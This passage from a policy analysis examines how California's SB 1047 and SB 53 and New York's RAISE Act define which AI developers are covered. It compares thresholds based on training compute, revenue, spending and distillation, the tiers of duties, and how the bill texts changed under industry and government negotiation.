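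SB 1047's two conditions, training compute and its price, both belong to the cost family, so they were more alike than they looked. The report mentions only the $100 million condition when it describes the bill. Revenue belongs to the developer family. A threshold from the model family would address Newsom's worry about small dangerous models. One from the impact family would address his worry about high-risk settings, since the experts include the type of use in that family as well as the number of users.

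The report's default advice is to pick the measure that fits the law's purpose. A legislature that wants to protect start-ups could exempt small businesses by head count or revenue. If it wants to prevent misuse, it could classify developers by how their models perform in tests for dangerous capabilities. If it is concerned about large-scale disruption to society, it could set the threshold by impact.

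This advice would have helped with SB 1047, whose drafters had used one trigger both to find dangerous models and to reassure start-ups.

### Three practical tests

The best-fitting quantity may still be impractical, so Bommasani and colleagues add three considerations.

The first is determination time, the point at which anyone can measure the quantity. A developer can estimate training compute while budgeting for a model, but it can evaluate the model only after finishing it and count users only after releasing it. A law can't sensibly regulate how a developer handles its training data if the developer learns only after release that the law applies.

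Measurability is about how hard a quantity is to measure and whether people agree on the method. There are fairly authoritative methods for counting training operations, but the report leaves open which evaluations of dangerous capabilities are trustworthy enough to use in deciding who has legal duties.

External verifiability is whether an outsider can check the figure. The experts cite an earlier New York AI policy that may have failed because it let regulated companies decide whether they were covered. Outsiders can sometimes reproduce an evaluation, but they may need to monitor data centres to check training compute, and they may have no way to observe the size of a training data set.

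The three tests often conflict. Compute does well on timing and measurement but badly on verification. Evaluations of a finished model are easier to verify but come too late for any duty that begins before training. Impact becomes clear even later, and the developer of an open model may never know how many people use it. A legislature that wants duties to begin before training is therefore largely limited to thresholds based on the developer or on cost, including compute, whatever it thinks of compute as a measure of danger.

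These considerations had some effect on the law. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to weigh very similar ones when it reviews the act's definitions, and a California State Assembly analysis described the bill as an attempt to implement the report's recommendations.

### Compute as a first filter

Bommasani and colleagues advise against basing thresholds on training compute alone. Different kinds of model, such as text and image models, use very different amounts of compute, and better algorithms reduce the amount needed for a given capability. Training compute also does not measure how many people will use a model or what they will use it for. The shift towards inference scaling, distillation and training on data generated by other models makes compute even less reliable as a measure, because it is unclear which operations to count.

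They conclude that compute thresholds, "if used at all", may work best as an initial filter to identify, with little effort, developers who may deserve closer attention. Other researchers had already recommended this in papers including *Training Compute Thresholds* and the Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*.

A filter works in two stages. Suppose a law requires anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to notify the state and test the model. The developer has further, heavier duties only if the tests find a dangerous capability. The first stage is simple because it needs only one number, and only the few models above the threshold need the more demanding evaluation.

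SB 1047 had something like a second stage, an exemption for models that lacked hazardous capabilities, until the Assembly committee removed it in June 2024. A second stage would have addressed part of Newsom's second objection, since a large model that proved harmless would have been exempt from the stringent standards.

A two-stage test does not answer Newsom's first objection, because a small but dangerous model would fall below the first threshold and never reach the second stage. The state could lower the first threshold, which might be tolerable because the duty to notify and test is light. But at $2 an hour for an H100, a run of 10^25 operations costs only about $14 million, which many start-ups could raise, and a specialised biology model might need far less. To cover such models, a law needs a separate trigger that does not depend on compute.

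The report also says that monetary cost and data set size are difficult to calibrate across developers, so compute may still be the most attractive of the three measures. SB 1047's cost condition, the other half of its definition, had this difficulty.

### Thresholds on the developer

The experts are more negative about "generic developer-level thresholds", which they call generally undesirable. A small organisation can build an influential and possibly risky model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may also look small by conventional measures such as head count. Because such a threshold measures the whole business, it could also cover an enormous company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI.

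The warning against generic size thresholds can be reconciled with the advice that small-business exemptions may be appropriate. "Generic" thresholds are customary business measures that ignore the specifics of the AI industry, and the warning applies most clearly to a law that uses such a measure by itself. If a law also requires a company to have trained a frontier model, it won't cover an enormous company that is only experimenting. But any exemption for small businesses will also exempt a small developer with a dangerous model. The report does not say how a legislature should choose between encouraging start-ups and covering that developer.

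### Changing the metric as well as the number

Bommasani and colleagues want legislatures to provide a way to replace whatever metrics they choose, as well as a way to update the values. Citing an international scientific report on AI safety, they say that training compute for the leading models grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer moves from 10^25 to 10^26 operations in about 20 months, so a fixed threshold soon covers many ordinary models. Raising the threshold solves that problem, but it does not help if capability starts to depend mainly on the computing power used to run a model, because training compute is then the wrong measure.

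Their example is the EU's AI Act, under which the regulator may consider criteria other than the 10^25 threshold, including the size of the data set, results on capability tests and whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also issue an alert about a model that meets no numerical threshold. The smaller models Newsom warned about would need a separate route like this to be covered, though it relies on the panel noticing them.

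Experts elsewhere also preferred using several measures. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) asked 166 experts about 98 statements between August and October 2024, when SB 1047 passed and Newsom vetoed it. They generally agreed that different purposes should have different types of threshold. The survey recorded what experts wanted, and no government had yet tried most of the alternatives.

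### What changed between the draft and the final report

The March draft already contained the main points on thresholds. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, a comment written in their own names, Arnold and Bernardo (2025), two staff members of the Institute for Law & AI, praised the draft for recognising that thresholds need updating and for preferring compute, combined with other metrics, to thresholds based on the developer. The draft also included the three practical tests and the remark about exempting small businesses.

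The Working Group received more than 60 submissions. According to its summary, many stressed that thresholds have to adapt. Some commenters called compute thresholds useful and necessary, while others wanted the report to dismiss them more firmly, but all of them acknowledged significant flaws. Bommasani and colleagues say that in the final text they strengthened the critique of relying exclusively on training compute, put more emphasis on updating, and added mentions of distillation, algorithmic efficiency, modified models and kinds of impact other than the number of users. The mention of other kinds of impact brought the chapter closer to Newsom's point about high-risk settings.

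Arnold and Bernardo had asked for more emphasis on updating, noting that developments such as distillation and algorithmic efficiency could make a compute threshold obsolete. They may have influenced the revision, but the Working Group summarised the comments without naming anyone and also attributed its changes to further review and the pace of the field. They wrote, incorrectly, that SB 1047's final text had no updating mechanism except an adjustment for inflation. A state agency could have changed the compute threshold starting in 2027.

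The final report did not adopt their four additional tests: how closely a measure tracks risk, how hard it is to circumvent, how clearly a company can tell whether it is covered, and how well the measure lasts. Omitting the first matters most, because the report's three tests only assess whether a threshold is practical, and a threshold could pass all three while identifying the wrong models. The general advice to match the threshold to the law's purpose partly addresses this, but less explicitly.

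Other public comments discussed coverage less. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties group, wrote one sentence on the subject, welcoming the draft's discussion of other metrics alongside compute. Anthropic praised the emphasis on transparency in its public response and did not mention coverage thresholds.

Arnold and Bernardo also thought that legislators spent too much effort arguing over one number. They suggested exempting some groups, such as small businesses, or giving them fewer duties. A smaller company might, for example, have to report on its models without performing the same evaluations as a large one. The final chapter did not develop this idea, but SB 53 later used a version of it.

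## SB 53: covering developers by compute and revenue

In under two months, SB 53 went through four definitions of who must comply. Until July 2025 the bill dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. On July 8 Wiener rewrote it to require disclosures from any developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Eight days later an Assembly committee added a revenue threshold. Amendments in early September raised that threshold fivefold, then gave companies below it a shorter list of duties.

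| Text | Who had duties | Revenue condition | Models the duties applied to |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 8 | "Large developers": anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations | None | All the developer's foundation models, unless it explained an exclusion |
| July 16 amendments | Large developers that also met the revenue condition | Above $100 million | Unchanged |
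| September 2 | Large developers that also met the revenue condition | Above $500 million | Foundation models |
| September 5, kept in the signed act | All "frontier developers", with more duties for "large frontier developers" | Above $500 million, for the extra duties only | Mainly models above 10^26 operations |

### Compute alone, then revenue

The July 8 text defined "large developer" by training compute alone. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the July 16 hearing, noted that the threshold matched one of SB 1047's and was ten times the EU's.

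Wiener and his sponsors thought the compute threshold was enough to spare small companies. Wiener told the committee that companies above it were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training. The Secure AI Project, one of the sponsors, wrote that the bill would impose "no burden on smaller companies". The July 8 findings also stated that only highly resourced developers spending such sums would reach 10^26 operations. This overstated the cost, since a run just over the threshold can cost less than $100 million on newer chips. The committee seems to have deleted the finding, since its amendments renumbered the ones after it.

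Once a company had crossed the threshold, the July 8 duties applied to its smaller foundation models too. Its safety protocol had to explain how, "if at all", it excluded models that posed no material catastrophic risk. A company that had trained a general model with 2 × 10^26 operations and a biology foundation model with 10^24 would have had to include the biology model in its protocol or explain why it had not. These duties partly addressed Newsom's complaint about small, specialised models, but only for models built by companies that also trained very large ones. The Chamber of Commerce coalition objected that developers should not have to justify leaving models out.

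On July 16 Wiener agreed to a second condition for coverage, gross revenue above $100 million in the preceding calendar year. To explain the change, committee staff quoted the Working Group's view that compute thresholds may work best as an initial filter, if at all, and said they wanted to avoid "undue burdens on smaller startups".

The wish to spare start-ups explains the revenue amendment much better than the Working Group's distrust of compute does. The group distrusted compute because it does not reliably indicate what a model can do, and revenue is an even less reliable indicator. The group also wanted the filter to identify companies for closer scrutiny, but the revenue condition exempted some of those companies from every duty.

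The new revenue condition is hard to reconcile with the sponsors' argument that the compute threshold alone already spared start-ups. The condition makes a difference only for companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations but have low revenue, which in practice means start-ups with rich investors.

The same package would have covered fewer companies but imposed heavier duties on them. The committee added yearly outside audits from 2030, a 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent threats to life, and penalties of up to $10 million for repeated, knowing violations that created serious danger.

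### Anthropic's two figures

The committee's staff pointed to Anthropic as a recent source for the $100 million figure. On July 7, the day before Wiener rewrote the bill, the company published *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), which proposed a disclosure law that would apply only to the largest developers of the most capable models. Anthropic suggested identifying these developers by combining thresholds for computing power, computing cost, performance in evaluations, revenue and research spending.

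Anthropic gave two example thresholds for exempting smaller developers: annual revenue of around $100 million, and research or capital spending of around $1 billion a year. It said it had discussed both figures internally. It asked start-ups what they thought the thresholds should be and recommended reviewing them periodically.

The proposal joins the two examples with "or", which leaves some doubt about how they were meant to work. Either figure alone may have been enough to make a company large, in which case the law would have covered a developer with heavy spending and few sales. Or Anthropic may have been listing two possible designs, and the committee chose one. A company that trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, spends $1.5 billion a year on chips and research, and has $20 million in revenue would have been covered under the first reading but exempt under the July 16 amendments.

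Neither of the committee's two analyses explains why the bill used only revenue. In July, the Chamber of Commerce coalition had warned Wiener against returning to SB 1047's test of money spent on computing power. That warning may have made a spending test less attractive, but the staff did not make that connection. Anthropic's figure also differed from SB 1047's because it covered a company's annual research or capital spending, not just the cost of computing for one model.

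### $500 million and a second tier

The bill's revenue threshold rose fivefold, to $500 million, before the bill gained a second tier of regulated developers. California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly floor, shows that the September 2 text had the $500 million threshold but only one class of regulated developer. Under that text, which stood for three days, a company that had trained a frontier model and earned $300 million a year would have had no duties. The September 5 text covered it again, as a "frontier developer" with lighter duties.

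The effect of each version is easier to see with four invented companies:

| Company | July 8 | July 16 | September 2 | September 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, revenue of $2 billion | Covered | Covered | Covered | Full duties |
| Trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, revenue of $300 million | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Lighter duties |
| Trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, revenue of $20 million | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Lighter duties |
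| Trained nothing above 5 × 10^25 operations, revenue of $2 billion | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The July 8 and September 5 texts cover the same three companies, so the bill ended with roughly the same coverage it had in July. In the September text, the revenue condition determines how much each covered company has to do.

Staff gave only a general reason for raising the revenue figure from $100 million to $500 million. The September 2 floor analysis repeats the July explanation about not overburdening smaller start-ups. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second analysis of *SB 53* (2025), prepared for a September 11 hearing, lists thirteen ways in which Wiener had narrowed the bill since July, all "to address opposition concerns". These included raising the revenue figure, removing the audits, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million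 to $1 million and taking contractors out of the whistleblower protections. The list does not link any change to a particular opponent or explain why $500 million was chosen over another figure.

According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener said he had worked intensively on the amendments with stakeholders, including the governor's administration. Adam Billen of Encode, one of the sponsors, said the last amendments came from negotiations with the administration and stakeholders, answered good-faith concerns about large developers, and added disclosure duties for small ones. Newsom's office therefore helped negotiate the final text before it reached him, though neither man said which side had proposed the revenue figure.

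Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, challenged Wiener on the revenue threshold, saying that bad actors might have less than $500 million in revenue and stay "under the radar". Wiener replied that he did not want to give start-ups the same obligations as Google, Meta or OpenAI, because some people would object that start-ups lack the resources. He said every company that trained a model of this size would still have some obligation, and that no law could stop someone determined to ignore it. His argument for the threshold is about what companies can afford. It does not show, and Wiener did not claim, that a model is less dangerous when its developer earns less.

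The September 5 text also limited the bill's main duties to "frontier" models, which it defined as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In July the Chamber of Commerce coalition had complained that the bill never defined a "frontier" model and treated all big foundation models alike. Under the new text, a company with a small biology model below that threshold no longer had to mention it in its framework. If that model caused a serious incident, the act would encourage but not require the company to tell the state.

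The exception is whistleblower protection, which Wiener told the committee also applies to smaller models. Employees must still work for a frontier developer to be protected, so someone who sees danger in the biology model is protected under this act only if their company has also trained a frontier model.

### Which operations count

SB 1047 had left open how to count compute used after a model's original training run. Under the committee's July amendments to SB 53, a developer adds the compute for the original run to the compute for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that adjusts a model by rewarding good results) and other material modifications. The signed act kept this rule and specified that the later modifications are those the developer itself makes.

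The company in the earlier example trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tunes it with another 5 × 10^25. Under SB 53 the total is 1.4 × 10^26, so the company is a frontier developer. Counting fine-tuning compute also prevents a company from staying below the threshold by using a modest amount of compute in the first run and most of it afterwards.

The rule does not mention failed experiments or the compute a developer uses to generate training data. If a company runs an existing model for months to produce that data, it could argue that the compute belongs to neither the training run nor a later modification. The rule also does not explicitly require a company that distils its model from a stronger one to count the compute used to train the stronger model.

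The July wording also created a problem for companies that build on other people's models, because it counted the original training run even if another company had done it. A business with more than $100 million in revenue might have become a large developer by downloading a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tuning it for a few thousand dollars. The September definition of a frontier developer mostly removes this risk. It refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", which most naturally means that a company has to supply the 10^26 operations itself.

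But this leaves a gap. Suppose a start-up adds 10^24 operations to another developer's openly published frontier model and releases the result. The start-up has not used enough compute to be a frontier developer, and the original developer is not releasing the new version, so neither appears to owe the public a report on it. SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's separate threshold for fine-tuning, so a company could add 5 × 10^25 operations to such a model without becoming a frontier developer.

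### When a company becomes covered

A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts to train a frontier model. The definition includes anyone who has "initiated the training" and intends to use enough compute, so a company six weeks into a planned run of 3 × 10^26 operations qualifies even if it has used only a tenth of that amount. Without those words, the duties would begin only when the run passed 10^26 operations, perhaps months later, and the ban on punishing whistleblowers would start too late for an employee who noticed a danger early in the run.

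The definition depends on the developer's plans, which outsiders cannot easily see. A company that planned a run of 9 × 10^25 operations would be outside the act until it decided, perhaps near the end of the run, to continue past the threshold. The definition does not specify whether a company stays covered if it plans a run of 3 × 10^26 operations and gives up after 2 × 10^25. Such a company initiated the training, but it never produced a frontier model and no longer intends to.

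The revenue test is based on the previous calendar year. A frontier developer that earns $300 million in 2025, $900 million in 2026 and $400 million in 2027 has the lighter duties in 2026, the full duties in 2027 and the lighter duties again in 2028. A fast-growing company can therefore have up to a year of high revenue before its extra duties start, but it knows its tier on January 1 if it has finished its accounts.

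By September 5, the bill had widened the revenue test in one respect by including the revenue of affiliates. The July amendments had counted the revenue of "the person" that trained the model. On a literal reading, a laboratory with $40 million in sales could therefore have counted as small even if it belonged to a group with $30 billion.

When Assemblymember Joe Patterson asked about developers outside California, Wiener answered that the law applies to those doing business in the state, and that as far as he knew, all developers of frontier models did. By his account, a Texan or Chinese company that sells access to a frontier model in California has the same duties as one based in San Francisco.

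### What each tier must do

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out the duties for both tiers in its September analysis:

| Duty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic report when releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Add summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | No | Yes |
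| Report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours of discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Refrain from punishing employees who report catastrophic danger | Yes | Yes |
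| Write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and review it every year | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments for models in internal use, by default every three months | No | Yes |
| Give employees an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company | No | Yes |
| Pay civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

The basic report has seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. Wiener described these to the committee as "basic high level safety details". Only the last two have much to do with safety, and neither requires any testing. A start-up that releases a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations must publish these items, but it does not have to disclose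 whether the model can help someone make a weapon.

The duty to publish also depends on release. A smaller frontier developer that keeps its model for its own use doesn't have to publish anything or send the state risk assessments. It must still report critical safety incidents, but these are narrowly defined. Theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, counts only if the theft results in death or bodily injury.

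Enforcement is weaker in the lower tier as well, since a smaller developer that never publishes its report faces no fine under the civil penalty clause. Employees can sue over retaliation and recover attorney's fees if they win, according to the bill digest published by CalMatters. The act also overrides local rules on the subject adopted since the start of 2025, so a city probably cannot add its own duties for the lower tier.

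The two tiers resemble Arnold and Bernardo's suggestion of fewer duties for smaller companies. Committee staff justified the design by saying it put stricter disclosure duties on "better-resourced" developers while keeping a baseline for everyone above the compute threshold. Under that baseline, a small company has to report a disaster caused by its frontier model, which the September 2 text would not have required.

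### What the companies and trade groups asked for

The Chamber of Commerce coalition made the most detailed requests about coverage. It opposed the bill unless amended, both in July and in September. Its main requests fared as follows:

| Request | Result in the September 5 text |
|---|---|
| Base coverage on a model's risk, whatever the developer's size | Rejected |
| Define frontier models and stop treating all big foundation models alike | Accepted, though by compute and not by capability |
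| Curb the Attorney General's power to change the definition | Accepted |
| State that the original developer has no duties for models that unrelated companies modify | Not added |

No group whose letter the committee quoted asked for a higher revenue figure. In its September letter, the coalition instead complained that the bill left out small companies with risky models. It also claimed that SB 53 covered frontier models only if their developers had at least $500 million in revenue, which overlooked the new lower tier. The Chamber of Progress, the trade group that had objected to SB 1047's fine-tuning rules, wanted a trigger based on capabilities, deployment context and specific uses. It also criticized a "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold", although the July 8 text had no such threshold and the July 16 amendments used revenue. It was probably repeating its objection to an earlier draft.

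If the increase to $500 million did meet an opponent's concern, that opponent asked for it outside these letters, most likely in the negotiations that Wiener and Billen described. The coalition's members may also have disagreed in ways the letters don't show. The July letter included a heading about "competing viewpoints in industry" and warned the legislature against giving anyone a competitive advantage. A company with $300 million in revenue had a reason to want a higher revenue threshold, while a company with $10 billion had none and might have preferred its smaller rivals to have the same duties.

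Anthropic was the only frontier developer on the committee's list of supporters. In its letter, it asked for no change to the thresholds and praised the bill for focusing on large companies and exempting smaller ones that were "less likely to develop powerful models". That supports a compute threshold but doesn't explain the revenue condition, which makes a difference only after a company has begun to train a frontier model. Anthropic had more than $500 million in revenue in 2025, so the higher figure did not reduce its own duties. But it had something to gain from making other large developers comply. It said that the bill would formalise practices it already followed, and that without the bill competitors might be tempted to cut back on safety and disclosure.

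The other large developers were absent from the September hearing. Dixon asked Wiener why the large platforms had taken no position, and he said he couldn't speak for them. OpenAI, Meta and Google are not on the lists of supporters or opponents, although Google and Meta belong to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which signed the coalition's letter. In August, OpenAI had written to Newsom asking California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI wanted to avoid duplicate rules, and the change would have helped it at any revenue threshold. The September text included a narrower provision that lets the state accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own if they are at least as strict.

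Andreessen Horowitz used a slogan about regulating harmful use instead of size, an approach that would have required a different kind of law. No revenue threshold could resolve its objection to basing coverage on size, but a higher one does reduce what the act costs the kind of start-ups the firm invests in.

### The final votes and Newsom's signature

Opposition in the legislature did not shrink as the bill became weaker. The committee approved the July version 10 to 0, and in September it approved the weaker version 12 to 1. The Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 before Wiener added the disclosure duties. It approved the amended bill 29 to 8 on September 13, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The two Senate votes were on very different bills, so comparing them can't show whether the revenue condition won or lost support.

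Newsom signed the act on September 29, saying in his public statement that it struck a balance between protecting communities and allowing the AI industry to thrive. That reason applies to the bill as a whole, and it fits the light duties at least as well as the definition of who has them. He did not repeat his objection from a year earlier about a false sense of security. SB 53 keeps SB 1047's compute threshold but drops its cost condition. It therefore gives some duties to developers whose training runs cost too little to be covered by SB 1047, while developers that SB 1047 would have covered have lighter duties overall under SB 53.

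## The RAISE Act as passed: covering developers by training spending

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025, five weeks before Wiener accepted a revenue condition in SB 53, so its sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, were not rejecting California's revenue test. Bores gave the leading AI companies a first draft around October 2024 and a second that December, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* (October 2025). The work began within weeks of the SB 1047 veto, and the bill kept SB 1047's compute and cost figures.

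### The sponsors' case

Both sponsors said they wanted to regulate only the largest companies. Gounardes said so when the bill passed the Senate. In the Assembly floor debate, Bores said he had limited the bill to the largest models and companies because it dealt only with the most extreme harms.

Bores justified the bill as a remedy for competitive pressure. He thought AI companies had not kept the voluntary safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023. In his interview with Transformer, he said the law had to counter a strong incentive to cut corners on safety, whether to meet quarterly profit targets or to raise money. Companies with no revenue often have the greatest need to raise money, so his argument applies to them at least as well as to established ones. A trigger based on training spending can cover such a company, while SB 53's revenue test leaves it in the lighter tier.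 The journalist, rather than Bores, drew this comparison and gave Safe Superintelligence as a likely example.

The spending trigger also excludes businesses that only use AI, because they spend nothing on training. In the floor debate, Assemblymember Brian Maher asked whether someone could face penalties for sorting a list of names in a spreadsheet. Bores replied that a spreadsheet was not artificial intelligence under the bill, let alone a model trained with 10^26 operations and $100 million.

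### The definitions in the final text

Two definitions in S. 6953-B, the New York State Senate print that both houses passed, determine who has to comply. A "frontier model" is either of these:

- a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million
- a model produced by knowledge distillation from such a model, at a compute cost above $5 million

A "large developer" is a person or company that has trained at least one frontier model and has spent more than $100 million in total on compute to train frontier models. The act places all its duties on large developers and has no tier with lighter duties.

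The condition on total spending makes no difference for a company that trains a large model from scratch, because any model that meets the first definition has already cost more than $100 million. The condition matters for companies that build on someone else's model. Suppose a company spends $3 million fine-tuning another developer's frontier model. The act has no rule on fine-tuning, so one could argue that this company has "trained" a frontier model, but its spending is still $97 million short of the threshold for a large developer.

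The act values compute at cloud prices, as SB 1047 did, but counts only the "final training run". If a company spends $70 million on experiments and failed attempts and then $90 million on the run that produces its model, the act counts only the $90 million, so the model is not a frontier model. The act does not define "final", and because developers usually train a model in several stages, a company could argue that only the last and cheapest stage counts. A court would probably reject that reading because it would exempt almost every developer.

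Under the RAISE Act as passed, a new developer has no duties during its first large training run, because it becomes a large developer only once it "has trained" a frontier model. A first-time developer in New York would therefore not have to report the theft of a half-trained model under the act. SB 53 covers a developer from the start of training.

The main duties apply before a large developer deploys a frontier model. The act's definition of "deploy" begins with "to use a frontier model", with exceptions for training, developing and evaluating models and for complying with the law. A company with no customers that uses its frontier model for its own drug research would therefore need a safety protocol first. In *RTFB the RAISE Act*, the blogger Zvi, who had also analysed SB 1047, took "deploy" more narrowly to mean giving outsiders access. If the definition were that narrow, the act could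 still cover a developer with no revenue, but it would require very little of that developer until it had a product.

### A $120 million model and a $6 million copy

As an example of the second definition of a frontier model, suppose a company trains a large model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations at a compute cost of $120 million, then distils a smaller model from it for $6 million.

1. The large model exceeds both the compute and cost thresholds, so it is a frontier model.
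2. The company has now trained a frontier model and spent $120 million on frontier models, so it is a large developer.
3. The company trains the smaller model on the large model's outputs. This counts as knowledge distillation if the method is supervised learning (training on examples of the desired output) and the smaller model has "similar or equivalent capabilities".
4. The distillation cost more than $5 million, so the smaller model is a frontier model too. Before deploying it, the company must have a safety protocol that covers it, keep records of its tests and put safeguards in place. The ban on unreasonably risky releases applies to it as well.

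At the same price per operation, $6 million buys 5.5 × 10^24 operations, about an eighteenth of the compute threshold. The smaller model would probably not be a frontier model under SB 53.

The example works only if computing is fairly cheap. Under the earlier assumptions about the H100 chip, 1.1 × 10^26 operations cost $120 million at about $1.57 per chip-hour. At $2 an hour, $120 million buys only about 8.6 × 10^25 operations. The large model would then fall below the compute threshold, and neither model would be a frontier model.

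If the distillation had cost $4 million, the smaller model would not be a frontier model, even if it were just as capable. The clause covers only models distilled directly from one that meets the first definition, so a third model distilled from the $6 million one would not be a frontier model, even if the company spent another $6 million on it.

The capability condition is harder to apply than the cost condition. The act does not specify which tests show that two models have similar capabilities, or how close the results must be. The industry had raised the same objection to the capability clause that Wiener deleted from SB 1047.

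The clause partly addresses Newsom's objection that size-based laws miss small but dangerous models. It covers small models only if they get their abilities from a very large one. The act still does not cover a specialised biology model that a company trains from scratch with 10^24 operations.

### Distilling someone else's model

A company that distils another developer's model has no duties under the act unless it has spent more than $100 million on frontier models. If a start-up uses the outputs of the $120 million model to train a smaller one for $6 million, the smaller model is a frontier model, because the definition does not require the same company to have trained both. But the start-up has spent only $6 million on frontier models, so it is not a large developer. The company that trained the original did not develop the smaller model, so nobody has duties under the act for the smaller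 model.

The start-up would have to distil seventeen such models, at a total cost of $102 million, before the act applied to it. Splitting the work among several companies might not avoid coverage, because the act defines a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert.

A company can also become a large developer by acquiring a model. If a developer transfers all its intellectual property rights in a frontier model, the buyer takes over its duties, however little the buyer has spent on training. Without this rule, a large developer could remove a dangerous model from the act's coverage by selling it to a company with no training costs. The clause refers to a transfer by "a person", not "a large developer", so on a literal reading someone who bought the start-up's $6 million model would have duties that the start-up never had. The legislature probably did not intend that, since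 calling the buyer "the large developer" suggests that the seller was one before.

The distillation clause therefore brings more new models than new companies under the act. Zvi got an estimate from OpenAI's o3-pro model that probably no distilled model met the definition in June 2025, and that most later ones would come from companies already training frontier models. A chatbot's estimate is weak evidence, but companies that can spend $100 million on training are also the most likely to spend $5 million on distillation.

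### Where the $5 million floor belongs

Published summaries disagree about what the $5 million figure applies to. Cooley described it as the minimum a company must have spent on a single frontier model to count as a large developer. The AI Alliance, which campaigned on the bill after it passed, wrote that the act binds developers who spend more than $5 million on a frontier model or on one distilled from it. National Law Review's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) put the figure in the distillation clause.

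The final print matches the National Law Review's account. Cooley's account matches an earlier Senate print, S. 6953-A, which put the $5 million figure in the definition of a large developer and set no minimum for distilled models. That print also contained the audit duty and the whistleblower section that Cooley attributed to the act. A commenter on Zvi's post found that the Senate website's link to the full text led to an outdated version, so the mistake was easy to make.

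The AI Alliance's summary is more misleading about who must comply, because it leaves out the condition on total spending. A start-up that read it might conclude that a single $6 million distillation would bring the company under the act.

Moving the $5 million floor made almost no difference to which companies were covered, because a company that has spent more than $100 million on frontier models will nearly always have spent more than $5 million on one of them. In the distillation clause, the floor exempts cheap copies of frontier models, which mainly helps large developers. If a large developer distilled ten small models for phones at $300,000 each, all ten would have been frontier models subject to the act's duties under the earlier prints, but none would be under the final text.

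Another reader of Zvi's post thought the new floor protected smaller firms, such as a hypothetical hedge fund that had trained $100 million worth of specialised models and then let an intern distil a published frontier model for a few hundred dollars. The earlier prints would not have covered this fund either, because only spending on frontier models counts towards the total, and the fund's specialised models would not be frontier models unless one of them had cost more than $100 million by itself.

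### What changed before passage

The bill had three prints in each house. The New York State Senate published its first print on March 27, and its website shows the same definitions in the Assembly's first print. The final print appeared on June 9, three days before both houses voted, according to Plural Policy's *S 6953* (2025).

| Provision | As introduced | Second print | As passed |
|---|---|---|---|
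| Position of the $5 million floor | Definition of large developer | Definition of large developer | Distillation clause |
| Compute that counts towards cost | All compute used in training | All compute used in training | Final training run |
| Duties before a first frontier training run | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exemption for academic research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limited to models with a link to New York | No | Yes | Yes |
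| Yearly outside audit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | 5% of total compute cost, then 15% | $10 million, then $30 million | $10 million, then $30 million |

All three prints exempt accredited colleges and universities from the definition of large developer "to the extent" that they are engaged in academic research. A university that trained a frontier model for research and then sold access to it would probably lose the exemption for the commercial part of its work.

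The biggest change to coverage was removing the duty for newcomers. The bill's first two prints applied to anyone who set out to train a frontier model that would make them a large developer once trained. Before starting, they had to adopt a safety protocol and send a copy to the state, though they could leave out the parts on testing. The first print also required them to publish it. The newcomer duty would have covered a company without revenue months earlier than the final text does.

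The legislature also removed the state's only regular source of information about spending. The first print required large developers to report their total compute cost to the Attorney General every year, because fines were set as percentages of that cost. The second print replaced the percentages with fixed sums and dropped the report. Developers still had to determine whether they had passed $100 million, but they did not have to report the result to anyone.

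### The objections and the answers

On May 12, eight organisations and one individual sent legislative leaders a joint letter, R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025). The signatories included the Chamber of Progress, which had also opposed SB 1047, and NetChoice, another technology trade group. They argued that audits and testing before release would hurt "upstart model developers" most, and pointed to the more than 2,000 AI start-ups in New York.

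The letter did not mention the $100 million threshold, which would exempt nearly all of those start-ups. The Chamber of Progress later called the bill an eviction notice for 9,000 start-ups, and Zvi replied that none of them would have to do anything. He had not checked each company, but the act does not cover a start-up that spends less than $100 million on training unless it acquires a frontier model.

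The complaint about burdens is stronger for a start-up with enough investment to train a frontier model. A start-up with no revenue and one $120 million model would have the same duties as Google and face the same fines. Bores answered that the duties were light, telling the Assembly that an opponent's own memo had estimated the work at one full-time employee. Even at $300,000 a year, that employee would cost 0.25% of what the start-up had spent on its model. The estimate excludes fines and the cost of delaying a release that the developer considers too risky.

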